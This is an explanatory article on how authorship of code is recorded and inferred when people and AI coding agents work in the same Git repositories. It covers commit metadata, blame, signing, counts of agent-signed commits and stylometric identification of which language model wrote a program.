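# Attributing code, defects and responsibility when people and AI agents write software together

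## What a code repository records about who did what

Code attribution means establishing who wrote a piece of software and who changed it afterwards. Programmers use it to find the colleague who understands an odd line, to trace a defect and, occasionally, to settle a dispute over copyright or sabotage. Most of them keep their code in a repository, which is a project folder together with its history, recorded change by change by the version-control program Git. For most of Git's existence, the names in that history belonged to people, apart from some simple automation. Now many changes come from AI coding agents, which are language models that use tools to read a repository, edit files and run tests, and that may submit their changes with little human input. Their code ends up in the same files as human code, often in the same change.

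An invented online shop has a function that calculates the delivery fee. Ines, who runs the shop, asks for free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. An agent adds two lines to the function, but one of them tests for more than 50 euros, so an order of exactly 50 would still be charged for delivery. Oskar, a developer, corrects this by typing one character. Priya reads the result and approves it. Months later another colleague changes the checkout to pass totals in cents but forgets to update the delivery function, so every order of 50 cents or more now ships free.

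The agent wrote all but one character of the two lines. Priya typed nothing, but she is among those who submitted and approved them. The later edit to the checkout caused the defect without touching either line. Who must answer for the lost delivery fees depends instead on what each person had undertaken to check and on whatever rule the shop has adopted (the Linux kernel project has written one for agent-written code). A repository holds fairly direct evidence of who wrote and submitted code, indirect evidence of what caused a defect, and very little evidence of who is responsible.

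### What Git stores, and who fills it in

Git calls one recorded change a commit. Each commit holds the state of the files, a pointer to the commit before it, an author, a committer, a date for each of the two, and a message. In Git's own short definitions the author is the author of a piece of code and the committer is the person who put it into Git. They differ when, for instance, a maintainer applies a patch that a contributor sent by email. The agent's commit in the shop might look like this:

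```
commit 8b40d7c1
Author:     coding-agent <agent@vendor.example>
AuthorDate: 3 September 2026, 14:02
Commit:     coding-agent <agent@vendor.example>
CommitDate: 3 September 2026, 14:02

    Free delivery from 50 euros

    Requested-by: Ines <ines@shop.example>
```

The last line is a trailer, a structured line at the end of the message made of a key, a colon and a value. Common keys are Signed-off-by, Reviewed-by and Co-authored-by. Software can extract trailers automatically, which makes them convenient for statistics, but they are ordinary text. GitHub is a large hosting site for Git repositories, and its *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization* tells users to credit a co-author by typing the trailer into the message by hand. Git also has a command that adds any trailer to any message.

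Anyone can also put any name in the author and committer fields. According to the manual for Git's commit command, Git takes the names from settings in the user's current session, then from a configuration file, and if neither provides one, from the computer's own user name. Command options can override the author and the author date, and the name "has no effect on authentication". When someone uploads commits, GitHub checks the login of the uploading account but not the names inside the commits. So anyone can copy an agent's name and email address from an old commit onto their own new work, or put a human name on an agent's work.

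Git's records can also mislead when everyone uses it honestly. Git lets a user amend the latest commit, which replaces it with a new one that keeps the original author by default. If Oskar had amended the agent's commit instead of adding a second one, his correction would be part of a commit that lists the agent as author, and the committer field would be the only sign of his involvement. Git has no field for approval. Priya's approval is recorded on the pull request (the proposal to merge the commits into the main code), and the hosting site keeps that record outside Git unless somebody copies it into a trailer.

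### What a cryptographic signature adds

Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents, including names and dates, so any later alteration produces a different identifier. This protects against tampering but doesn't establish identity, because, as Packt's *Chain of trust* points out, the names are "fully configurable and under user control". Cryptographic signing partly solves this problem. The committer signs the commit with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this commit. GitHub puts a "Verified" badge on commits that pass this check.

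A verification badge on GitHub shows that a person or program was able to use a signing key. If Oskar has set Git to sign automatically and lets an agent commit on his laptop, the agent's commits carry his valid signature. The badge doesn't confirm the author field either. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* warns that when the committer signs work bearing another person's name, the signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author". GitHub also stores the result of its check and does not repeat it, so if a thief signs a commit with a stolen key and GitHub verifies it before the owner revokes the key, the commit keeps its badge.

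A missing signature proves little, because by default GitHub shows no status on an unsigned commit. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* describes a vigilant mode, which users who sign everything can turn on to have unsigned commits under their name labeled "Unverified". This makes impersonation visible, but only of users who have turned the mode on.

GitHub applies a stricter check to bots, verifying a bot's signature only if the request was made under the bot's own login and contained no custom author or committer details. A verified commit from an agent's account is therefore decent evidence that the agent's service submitted it. The account name alone is almost no evidence if someone has a reason to lie.

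### Blame on a five-line file

The usual way to ask Git about a particular line is the blame command, which shows, in Git's definition, "what revision and author last modified each line of a file". Priya wrote the original three-line delivery function in January. After the agent's commit and Oskar's correction, blame prints this:

```
3f1c9a2e (Priya         2026-01-12  1) def shipping(total):
c52e6f90 (Oskar         2026-09-04  2)     if total >= 50:
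8b40d7c1 (coding-agent  2026-09-03  3)         return 0
3f1c9a2e (Priya         2026-01-12  4)     fee = 4.95
3f1c9a2e (Priya         2026-01-12  5)     return fee
```

Blame now attributes line 2 to Oskar, who added an equals sign. It shows only the last change to each whole line, so it no longer shows the agent's part in line 2, though the older commit still records it. Someone investigating the free deliveries would start at line 2 and find Oskar, the one person who had fixed something there, but the commit that caused the problem changed another file. Most methods for tracing bugs to their origin build on blame and have the same problem.

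Routine maintenance also changes which names blame prints. The table shows what it would print for the same five lines after each of three common operations, applied separately.

| Line | As above | After reformatting | After a squash merge | After a rebase merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `def shipping(total):` | Priya | Priya | Priya | Priya |
| 2 `if total >= 50:` | Oskar | Lena | coding-agent | Oskar, new identifier |
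| 3 `return 0` | coding-agent | Lena | coding-agent | coding-agent, new identifier |
| 4 `fee = 4.95` | Priya | Lena | Priya | Priya |
| 5 `return fee` | Priya | Lena | Priya | Priya |

In the reformatting column a colleague, Lena, has replaced the spaces at the start of each indented line with tabs. The program behaves as before, but four of its five lines now carry her name. Git can skip specified commits when it assigns blame, and it then attributes each affected line to the previous commit that changed "that line or nearby lines". The result is an estimate because that commit may have changed only a nearby line. Git can mark the lines that it reassigned and those that it could not place. Large projects keep a list of commits to skip. The list for the 3D-graphics program Blender, *git-blame-ignore-revs*, is only for mass changes such as spelling corrections and automatic formatting with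 strictly no effect on function. One entry is a switch from two spaces to tabs, much like Lena's.

Moving code causes similar problems. When two blocks swap places within a file, plain `git blame` typically credits one of them to whoever swapped them. It has options to follow moved lines, but by default they need a match of at least 20 letters and digits within a file and 40 between files, so a line like `return 0`, moved alone, is too short to match.

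GitHub's default merge keeps every commit in a pull request, but a squash merge loses more because it combines them into one new commit on the main branch. In the shop, the agent's commit and Oskar's become a single commit, and since the agent's account opened the pull request, blame attributes both lines to the agent, including the character that Oskar typed. GitHub lists among the disadvantages of squashing that "you lose information about when specific changes were originally made" and about who authored the squashed commits. Until December 2019, whoever opened the pull request became the sole author of the squashed commit. GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019) announced that the site would start crediting every commit author as a co-author. This records Oskar's name but doesn't show which line he edited, because a co-author trailer covers the whole commit. The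 trailers are also part of the commit message, and GitHub's *Pull request merges* notes that the person merging can edit the default message, so Oskar's name may be lost too.

Rebasing keeps each commit's author but changes its identifier. Git sets the commits aside, moves the branch to a new starting point and reapplies them one by one. Git blame still shows the same people, but a bug report or an agent's log that cites an old identifier points to a commit that the main branch doesn't contain. GitHub's "rebase and merge" button also always replaces the committer information. The commits lose their signature verification too, because GitHub creates modified copies and doesn't have the user's key to sign them.

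### The two ways agents work

So far we have assumed that the shop's agent has its own account. Some agents work this way. A person assigns a task on the hosting site, the agent carries it out on the vendor's servers, and the commits arrive under a bot account such as Copilot or cursoragent. Blame then separates the agent's lines from people's, subject to the caveats above.

Other agents run on a developer's machine and commit with whatever identity Git finds there. If the agent in the example had worked this way, Oskar would be the author of both commits. Git blame would show his name beside lines 2 and 3, and his key might have signed the commits. The only trace of the agent would be a trailer in the commit message, such as a Co-Authored-By line for Claude, the model behind Anthropic's agent Claude Code. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) shows a real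 commit of each kind, one in a Microsoft project with Copilot as author and one in a browser-automation project with Claude as co-author.

An agent signature here means any explicit mark that an agent took part, whether a bot account, a trailer or a generated notice, and is unrelated to cryptographic signing. Agent signatures are optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, that Cursor lets users and administrators switch its trailer off, and that Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. A changed setting could therefore cause a jump in commits with agent signatures, with no change in who writes the code. A commit without an agent signature might be a person's work or an agent's, and it's often impossible to tell which from the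 repository alone.

### How to grade an attempt at attribution

Researchers try to recover the missing information by searching for signatures or by inferring authorship from the code and the commit message. Four terms describe how well these methods work.

Suppose agents wrote 60 of a project's 1,000 commits, a base rate of 6%. This is close to the 5.9% share of signed agent commits in the data on which Horikawa and colleagues tested their detectors. A detector flags 100 commits, of which agents wrote 30. Its precision, the share of flagged commits that agents wrote, is 30%. Its recall, the share of the agents' commits that it flagged, is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

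Hora and Robbes searched the author and co-author fields of more than 1.2 million commits for agents' names and found 48,563 matches. Because a search for "claude" could also match a human contributor called Claude, they inspected 500 of the matches by hand. All 500 were correct, so precision in the sample was 100%. Recall is unknown, because nobody can count the agent commits that don't name an agent in those fields.

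Many detectors give each commit a score and let the user choose the cut-off. ROC AUC evaluates the scores without a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. If two agent commits score 0.9 and 0.4, and two human commits score 0.6 and 0.1, the agent commit scores higher in three of the four agent-human pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

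Precision depends heavily on how common agent commits are, but AUC does not. The detector in the 1,000-commit project wrongly flagged 70 of 940 human commits, about 7%. On a test set of 500 agent and 500 human commits, the same error rates would produce 250 correct flags and about 37 false ones, raising precision from 30% to 87%. A paper that reports only AUC or only results from a balanced test set can make a detector look far more useful than it would be in a real repository.

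Closed-set attribution picks the author from a fixed list of candidates, while open-set attribution can also return "none of these". Suppose five candidates wrote 80 of 100 programs and a stranger wrote the other 20. A closed-set method can get at most 80 right, because it attributes all of the stranger's programs to the candidates. If an open-set method rejects 15 of the stranger's programs, wrongly rejects 8 of the candidates' programs and attributes the other 72 correctly, it gets 87 right and misattributes 5 of the stranger's programs instead of all 20. Attribution in a public repository is nearly always an open-set problem, since anyone may contribute and vendors keep releasing new agents.

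## Counting agent commits in 180 million repositories

Agent signatures are optional but easy to search for, so attempts to measure agents' contributions usually begin by counting them. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) counted them in more than 180 million repositories. They used World of Code, a research collection of Git histories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and many smaller sites that links each commit to its author, files and project. Their snapshots of it date from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. Many repositories are copies of others and include the same history, so they first grouped the copies to avoid counting duplicated commits.

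### Four kinds of trace

The traces a search can find depend on how the agent works. Suppose different agents had added the two delivery lines to the shop's function. An agent with its own account would appear in the author field, as in the commit shown earlier. An agent on Oskar's laptop might commit under his name and add "Generated with Claude Code" to the message. With Aider, an open-source terminal tool, the author field would read "Oskar (aider)". The code editor Cursor might leave no trace in the commit, and the only hint would be the repository's .cursorrules file, which holds the shop's instructions to the agent.

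Khosravani and Mockus searched for all four kinds of trace and checked samples of the matches by hand. The table shows how many sampled matches were correct.

| Trace | What the search looks for | Example | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The agent's own identity as author | OpenHands | 100% of 92 | 100% of 92 |
| Message signature | A trailer or fixed phrase in the commit message | Replit | 75.0% of 80 | 90.5% of 95 |
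| Author-name suffix | A tool's name attached to a person's name | Aider | 78.9% of 38 | 86.8% of 38 |
| Configuration file only | Settings or instructions for the agent | Cursor | not measured | 92.0% of 50 |

For some agents, only one of the searches works. In the December 2024 snapshot, searching for Aider's configuration files found only four in the collection, while searching for its name suffix found 355 developers and 25,215 commits. Cursor's configuration files appeared in 28,909 projects, but no commit named it.

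The samples are small, so the 75% for message signatures could plausibly be anything from 65% to 83%, and it pools several agents. (The paper reports 495 hand labels, but the sample sizes it lists add up to 485.) A search for "Claude" as an author's display name also matched programmers called Claude. All eight matches in the October 2025 sample were wrong, as were half of those in the April 2026 sample. A broad search for "codex" picked up commits about unrelated projects and data fields with that name, so Khosravani and Mockus replaced it with a stricter one.

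A search can also miss nearly all of an agent's commits. The first pattern for Replit, a service that builds apps from a description, was the phrase "Generated by Replit", which matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. Replit also marks its commits with a trailer called Replit-Commit-Author, and adding that to the search raised the count to 312,705. An error that large is easy to notice, but if the pattern had missed only half of Replit's commits, the total would have looked normal and a precision check would not have revealed the gap.

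A correct match also doesn't show how much of the commit the agent wrote. Khosravani and Mockus classed seven of 146 correct message-signature matches as human work with an agent as co-author and the rest as the agent's own. They labeled each commit from its message and a link to its project, and neither shows who typed which line. They recommend reading these matches as commits that an agent touched. They didn't measure the split between the two classes across the full set of matches.

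### 28,154 commits or 850,157

The search method affects the count most for Claude Code. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits whose author had the address Anthropic gives its agent. When they also searched commit messages, the total rose to 850,157. The bot-account lookup, the method most studies of agent adoption rely on, therefore found only 3.3% of the known commits in that snapshot, and 4.0% in the April 2026 snapshot. It misses so many because Claude Code usually commits under the developer's name and leaves its signature in the message. In the October snapshot, the lookup alone would have ranked Claude Code fifth among the agents. The combined search ranks it second, behind GitHub Copilot's autonomous agent, which had 1,127,201 commits.

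Khosravani and Mockus call the combined total a lower bound, since there may be traces they didn't search for. That would be right if every match were genuine, but nearly all of the total comes from message signatures, and a quarter of the signatures they checked in this snapshot were false. The rate for Claude Code alone is unknown and could be higher or lower than this pooled figure. If a quarter of the 850,157 were wrong, about 640,000 would remain, still more than 20 times what the bot-account lookup found. The lookup therefore clearly misses most of Claude Code's commits, even though the exact total is uncertain.

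In the later snapshot, 315,426 projects had at least one signed agent commit between December 2025 and April 2026. Agents' share of commits in these projects, excluding older kinds of bot, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. The share across all public repositories must be lower, because this calculation leaves out every project where no agent signed a commit. Comparisons between snapshots are even less reliable, because each snapshot covers more repositories than the one before and lacks some of the most recent commits.

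Configuration files give some indication of the agent use that signatures miss. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects contained a configuration file for Claude, and 13,407 of them (63.6%) also had at least one signed Claude commit. The rest may have set the agent up and never used it, or used it without leaving a signature, and their repositories would look the same in either case.

### Codex disappears from commits, Claude Code from pull requests

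Another way to count agents is to look for their pull requests. Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan did this to build AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. The dataset also includes human pull requests for comparison and labels for the type of work, which a language model assigned from the pull request titles. Khosravani and Mockus compare AIDev's totals with their own.

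| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the October 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The two columns cover different periods, and one pull request can hold many commits, so the ratio within a row means little. The useful comparison is the order of the agents, which is almost reversed between the columns. Someone who had only AIDev would conclude that Codex does most of the agent work on GitHub and that hardly anyone uses Claude Code, the opposite of what they would conclude from the commits alone.

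Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how each agent delivers its work. Codex and Cursor run in the cloud and submit pull requests. Projects often squash each pull request into a single commit, which removes the agent's name. Codex's work is especially easy to miss because Codex has no bot account of its own. Claude Code commits directly, and many of its commits never pass through a pull request that names the agent. This explanation is consistent with how squash merging changes Git's records, but the paper doesn't report how many Codex pull requests were squashed.

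A comparison of repositories over the same months gives a similar result. The commit search found 7,102 repositories that used Claude Code during the months AIDev covers, and AIDev missed 79% of them. AIDev lists 84,704 repositories with pull requests from Codex, and the commit search found 37 of those.

The method of counting also affects what kind of work agents appear to do. In AIDev, 43.0% of the agents' pull requests add features, against 29.4% of people's. Among direct commits, Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider fix bugs more often than people in the same projects do. Differences between agents don't seem to explain this contrast fully, because Devin, which appears in both datasets in large numbers, shows it too. New features make up 45% of Devin's pull requests and 21% of its commits, while fixes make up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. (These percentages cover only titles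 and messages that state the type of change in a standard form.) The pull requests and the commits come from partly different repositories, which may account for some of the difference. Claims about what agents mostly do should therefore include the method of counting.

### Signed commits in widely used packages

Most public repositories are small and have few users, so a census of all of them is a poor guide to the software that other software relies on. For that, we can look at the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most depended-on packages in sixteen registries, the public catalogues from which programmers download ready-made code. The share of commits in these repositories with an explicit mark of AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Over the same period, the share of active repositories with at least one marked commit rose from 2.4% to 15.4%.

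These figures count commits that list an agent as author or committer, name an AI tool in a Co-authored-by or Assisted-by trailer, or contain one of a few notices that particular tools add. Nearly all of the growth came from commits in which a person declared help from AI. Commits under an agent's own identity made up 0.40% of the total at the start of the year and 0.41% at the end, so someone who checked only for bot accounts would have seen almost no growth.

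Much of the rise came from Claude Code, whose co-author trailers went from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026. Cursor's rose from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2. A general shift in attitudes toward disclosure would have raised all three substantially. A surge in the use of Claude Code is the more likely explanation, since Anthropic released two new Claude models in February.

The rate of marked commits also varies widely between projects. Only 687 of the 3,533 repositories active during the year had any marked commits, and ten repositories accounted for 41% of all the marks. Packages for Microsoft's .NET platform had one of the highest rates, 6.84%, but the figure drops to 0.88% without the repositories of Microsoft and a few closely related owners. The same marks appear on 1.05% of commits from the first half of 2026 in fifteen large projects that the analyst firm RedMonk had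 selected for its own count, compared with 4.13% in the wider set. A percentage for "open source" as a whole therefore depends heavily on which projects are in the sample.

All of these percentages are lower bounds on AI use. Developers leave no mark when they paste in code from a chatbot or switch off the agent's signature, and a squash merge can delete an existing mark. As in the larger census, configuration files point to AI use that the signatures miss. Of the repositories, 353 contained instructions for coding agents, and 125 of those had no marked commit all year.

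### A co-author who wasn't there

A count of signatures can also overcount by crediting an agent that did little or nothing. This happened to users of Visual Studio Code in the spring of 2026. The release notes for Visual Studio Code, *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), describe a new setting that adds a Co-authored-by line for Copilot when a commit includes AI-generated code. "Off" adds nothing, "chatAndAgent" covers code from Copilot's chat or agent mode, and "all" also covers inline completions, the short suggestions that appear while someone types. The default was "off".

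In April, Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, proposed changing the default to "all". Dmitriy Vasyura of the Visual Studio Code team reviewed the change and merged it on April 16. According to It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, Microsoft didn't tell users. They found out from their own commits. One developer in the online discussion *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author* got the co-author line after autocomplete changed a single variable name, and another got it after accepting a typo correction. heise online's *WTF* describes a user who deleted the line from the commit message by hand and found it there again after publishing the commit.

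Copilot contributed something in the first two cases, though few people would call it co-authorship. Other complaints were more serious because the attribution was false. It's FOSS reported that the line appeared on commits that people had written entirely without Copilot, even when they had disabled it.

Microsoft retreated in two steps. The notes for version 1.118 of Visual Studio Code (2026), dated April 29, announced the co-author line as a default for "chat and agent workflows", which excludes inline completions. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reported that the default then went back to "off", so as of May 2026 the editor added the line only for users who had turned it on. The notes for version 1.119 of Visual Studio Code (2026), dated May 6, don't mention the reversal. Vasyura denied any ill intent, attributed the original change to "a desire to support functionality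 that some customers expect", and said that many similar tools do the same.

The episode probably had little effect on the counts above. Khosravani and Mockus end their monthly trend in March 2026, before the default changed. In the widely used packages, 4,857 marks name Copilot over the year, and at least 4,613 of them belong to commits by Copilot's autonomous agent. Fewer than 250 could have come from the editor, far too few to explain the rise to 5.32%.

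A false line can matter much more to an individual developer. One user quoted by Windows Central worried that it would "look like I use a not-company-approved AI". An employer who searched for Copilot's name would find the commit and might well believe the line.

Even when the setting works as intended, it marks commits unevenly, because Visual Studio Code adds the line only to commits that the user makes inside the editor. If Oskar accepts a long function from Copilot, the commit lists Copilot as a co-author when he makes it in the editor with the setting on, but doesn't mention Copilot when he makes it from the command line.

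Copilot's cloud agent follows yet another convention. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), its commits list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author. Anyone comparing the two kinds of Copilot commit has to know which field to read in each.

### Why developers disclose or stay vague

Users can change or remove the signatures of Claude Code and Cursor as well, so a signature reflects both the vendor's default and the user's decision to keep it. In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) set out to explain that decision. The paradox is that open-source communities expect contributors to be open about where code comes from, but a developer who admits to using AI may attract suspicion or extra scrutiny.

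Kraishan searched GitHub for commit messages from 2023 to 2025 that contained the names of AI tools or phrases such as "AI generated", and analyzed 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories. A program sorted the messages by their wording. Of these, 29.5% explicitly credited the tool with the work, as in "generated by Copilot", and 1.0% acknowledged help without crediting authorship, as in "ChatGPT helped". Another 64.8% only mentioned a tool, and the remaining 4.8% contained none of the terms.

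The paper's abstract adds up the first three groups and reports "widespread AI usage (95.2% of commits)". Kraishan collected the commits by searching for AI tools, so nearly all of them mention one, and the figure doesn't measure how widely AI is used. The largest group also includes messages such as "Adding Copilot support", from developers who were building something that works with Copilot and may not have used it themselves. The paper's method calls for repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), yet 92.8% of the commits come from repositories with fewer.

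Among commits that involved Claude, 80.5% explicitly credited the tool, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. A difference in how the tools handle credit could explain this gap. Claude Code writes its own credit into the commit message unless the user changes it, while Visual Studio Code had no setting for crediting Copilot until 2026, after Kraishan had collected the data. This is a simpler explanation than Kraishan's interpretation that developers use disclosure to manage how their peers see them, which would require Claude and Copilot users to have very different attitudes. It may also account for part of the rise in explicit credit from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% in late 2025, since Claude Code's first commits date from early 2025.

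Among the 3,239 commits that Kraishan could link to a pull request, those with explicit credit drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments. The tone of the comments stayed neutral, and the choice of tool predicted the community's response far better than the wording did. If these results hold more widely, disclosure has only minor drawbacks in public projects. Developers may still expect worse, and the drawbacks may be more serious in a company that forbids certain tools.

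Kraishan inferred developers' motives from what they wrote and didn't ask them for their reasons. The complaints about Visual Studio Code are more direct evidence, though they come only from people annoyed enough to post. One objected that autocompletion isn't authorship, and another feared trouble at work. A developer with either objection might remove an accurate signature as readily as a false one.

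### From signatures to agent use

Suppose a search finds agent signatures on 80 of a project's 1,000 commits, and a hand check suggests that nine in ten are genuine. Agents then openly took part in about 72 commits. This is a lower bound on their involvement, provided the hand check was sound and no tool was crediting agents for trivial suggestions by default at the time.

The count doesn't show who wrote the 920 unsigned commits. If the project's agents sign everything they do, people wrote all 920. If agents took part in 500 commits and mostly left no signature, 428 of the 920 (47%) are partly or wholly theirs. The search returns the same 80 signatures in both cases. Distinguishing them would require evidence from the code itself or from how its authors describe and submit it.

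## Telling which language model wrote a program

The style of the code in an unsigned commit can help identify its author. Two authors who solve the same problem usually choose different names, comments and control structures, and a classifier can learn to tell them apart from samples of their earlier work. Researchers used this technique, called code stylometry, to identify people before coding agents existed. They now use it to identify language models, with accuracies above 95% in some experiments. Those experiments use complete programs, each written by a single author from a short list, and these conditions are rare in a shared repository.

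### Layout, words and syntax trees

Here are two ways to write the shop's delivery function:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    fee = 4.95
    return fee

def shipping(order_total):
    # Orders of 50 euros or more ship free
    return 0 if order_total >= 50 else 4.95
```

Both programs charge the same fee for every order. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) combined three kinds of feature that can tell such programs apart.

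| Kind of feature | What it measures | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Tabs or spaces, blank lines | Spaces, no blank lines | The same |
| Lexical | Words, comments, line length | `total` and `fee`, no comment | `order_total`, one comment, longer lines |
| Syntactic | Shape of the syntax tree | An if statement, an assignment and a return | A return that contains a condition |

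A syntax tree is a diagram of the code's grammar, in which each construct branches into its parts. In the first version, the function branches into an if statement, an assignment and a return, and the if statement branches into a comparison and a return. In the second version, the function has one branch, a return, which leads to a conditional expression. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues counted how often each pair of directly connected nodes occurred in a file, and these pairs were the most informative features. Deleting the comment would not affect them, and renaming the variables would not affect a pair such as "if, return".

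The programs came from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems. Shared problems matter because if Priya wrote only checkout code and Oskar only database code, a classifier could tell them apart by subject instead of style. For each of 250 contestants, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained the classifier on eight C++ solutions and tested it on a ninth. The classifier was a random forest of 300 decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to a file's features and votes for one author. It named the right contestant 95% of the time. With 1,600 contestants, its accuracy was 92.83% according to the paper's results, though the abstract gives 94%.

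In a smaller test with 62 contestants, the syntactic features alone reached 96%, compared with 89% for layout and lexical features together. The syntactic set also counts the words at the ends of the syntax tree's branches, so this isn't quite a test of structure alone.

### Fragments from shared repositories

Contest entries are complete files by one person, but a file in a repository often has several authors. In *Git Blame Who?* (2017), Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues therefore tried the method on C++ projects from GitHub. They used Git's blame command to attribute each line to a person, and treated each unbroken run of lines under one name as a sample. The samples averaged 4.9 lines, about the length of the delivery function.

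Dauber and colleagues' classifier identified the right programmer out of 106 candidates for 73% of single samples. Averaging its predictions over two samples from the same programmer raised accuracy to 95%, and averaging over fifteen raised it to 99%. Averaging helps because the classifier's mistakes on different samples tend to favor different wrong programmers, so they cancel out. But it relies on all the samples having the same author. If Oskar and an agent on his laptop both commit under his name, grouping samples by account mixes the two authors' code.

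Differences in subject matter may also explain some of the accuracy, because these programmers, unlike the contestants, were not all solving the same problems. Git blame also mislabels some lines. To estimate the effect, Dauber and colleagues swapped author labels in the contest data. Accuracy fell by about as much as the share of labels swapped, so a few wrong labels reduce accuracy only slightly.

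Authors outside the list are a bigger problem. The usual remedy is to reject any attribution if the classifier's confidence is below a cut-off. This worked well on complete contest files. With 30 known contestants, a cut-off of 15% rejected all 420 files by strangers and only four correct attributions among the contestants' 150 files. It worked much less well on fragments. Dauber and colleagues used ten known programmers and five strangers, with the strangers' work making up about 85% of the test samples. At the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall for correct attributions, 39% of the accepted attributions were wrong, and the method rejected more than half of the correct ones.

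### Five language models and 32,000 C programs

Language models could be harder to tell apart than people because they learn from much the same public code, but researchers can collect as many samples from a model as they need. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether models have recognizable styles in C.

They wrote 300 task templates with blanks, such as a request to sort an array of a given size with a particular algorithm. Filling in the blanks produced 4,000 tasks, which they gave to eight models. They removed exact duplicates and programs that didn't compile, which left 32,000 programs, an equal number from each model. They used four fifths for training and the rest for testing.

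Bisztray and colleagues built their classifier from CodeT5+, a language model for code with an encoder that converts code into numbers and a decoder that writes new code. They discarded the decoder and attached a small network that converts the encoder's output into a probability for each candidate model. They then trained the classifier on the labeled programs, so it learned its own features instead of using a list like the one above. It reads only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each program.

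The main test used five models from different companies: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The classifier was right 95.40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. (The paper's conclusion rounds this up to 96%, and a later study quotes it as 94.5%.) In a separate test with only GPT-4.1 and the closely related GPT-4o, it scored 97.56%. The classifier did worst on DeepSeek's programs, recognizing 723 of 800. The differences between the models' programs can't be very subtle, because XGBoost, a conventional method that combines decision trees, reached 90.8% after less than a minute of training.

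Many of the differences are in the comments. For a program that only prints one message, GPT-4o wrote comments explaining both the printing and the final return, while GPT-4.1 wrote none. Bisztray and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model, on the five-way task with and without comments. Removing the comments lowered its accuracy from 92.65% to 85.45%. Most of the signal is therefore in the code itself, but a user could remove a noticeable part of it by telling the agent not to write comments.

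Another concern is that each template produced about 13 tasks, so an ordinary random split would put close variants of the same task in both the training and test data. A classifier could then score well by memorizing, for example, how GPT-4.1 sorts arrays. Bisztray and colleagues tried new templates with the two GPT models, and the classifier identified the models with 99% and 100% confidence, but they don't state how many programs this check included.

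### JavaScript without its names and comments

In October 2025, several of the same researchers ran a larger test, reported in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025). They gave each of twenty models the same 250 server-programming tasks ten times, and collected 50,000 programs. They altered every program with standard tools. Minifying removes comments and unnecessary whitespace, and mangling replaces names with short ones. Obfuscating makes the code deliberately hard to read, for instance by encoding its text, and deobfuscating partly reverses this. The table shows the accuracy of an improved version of the C classifier, which they retrained for each kind of code.

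| Code | Five GPT models | Ten models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 93.6% | 86.0% |
| Mangled | 90.0% | 89.7% | 83.6% |
| Deobfuscated | 89.9% | 89.8% | 79.9% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives slightly higher figures for ten and twenty models (94.6% and 88.5%), possibly because the detailed runs used a faster training method that lowered accuracy by a few points. Results for minified code were nearly the same as for mangled code. Tihanyi and colleagues report that accuracy was lower on obfuscated code, which has many more tokens, but the detailed results don't cover obfuscated code.

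All of these programs came through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, and the service could have added a hidden mark that revealed which model wrote each program. To rule this out, Tihanyi and colleagues obtained 500 new programs directly from OpenAI, for tasks that were not in their dataset. CodeBERT, another classifier they had trained, was only one or two percentage points less accurate at choosing among five GPT models on these programs. The result also suggests that CodeBERT hadn't merely memorized the tasks. This is better evidence than the check on the C programs, though it covers only unaltered code from one company's models.

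To see what could survive mangling, suppose someone translates the two delivery functions into JavaScript and mangles them:

```
function s(t){if(t>=50)return 0;let e=4.95;return e}
function s(t){return t>=50?0:4.95}
```

The comment and the original names are gone, but the first function still stores the fee in a variable before returning it and the second still returns it directly. This is a difference in dataflow, the route that values take through a program. An author who habitually stores intermediate results would leave the same pattern in many programs, whatever the names. (Some minifiers also simplify statements and could turn the first function into the second, so the surviving signal depends on the tool.)

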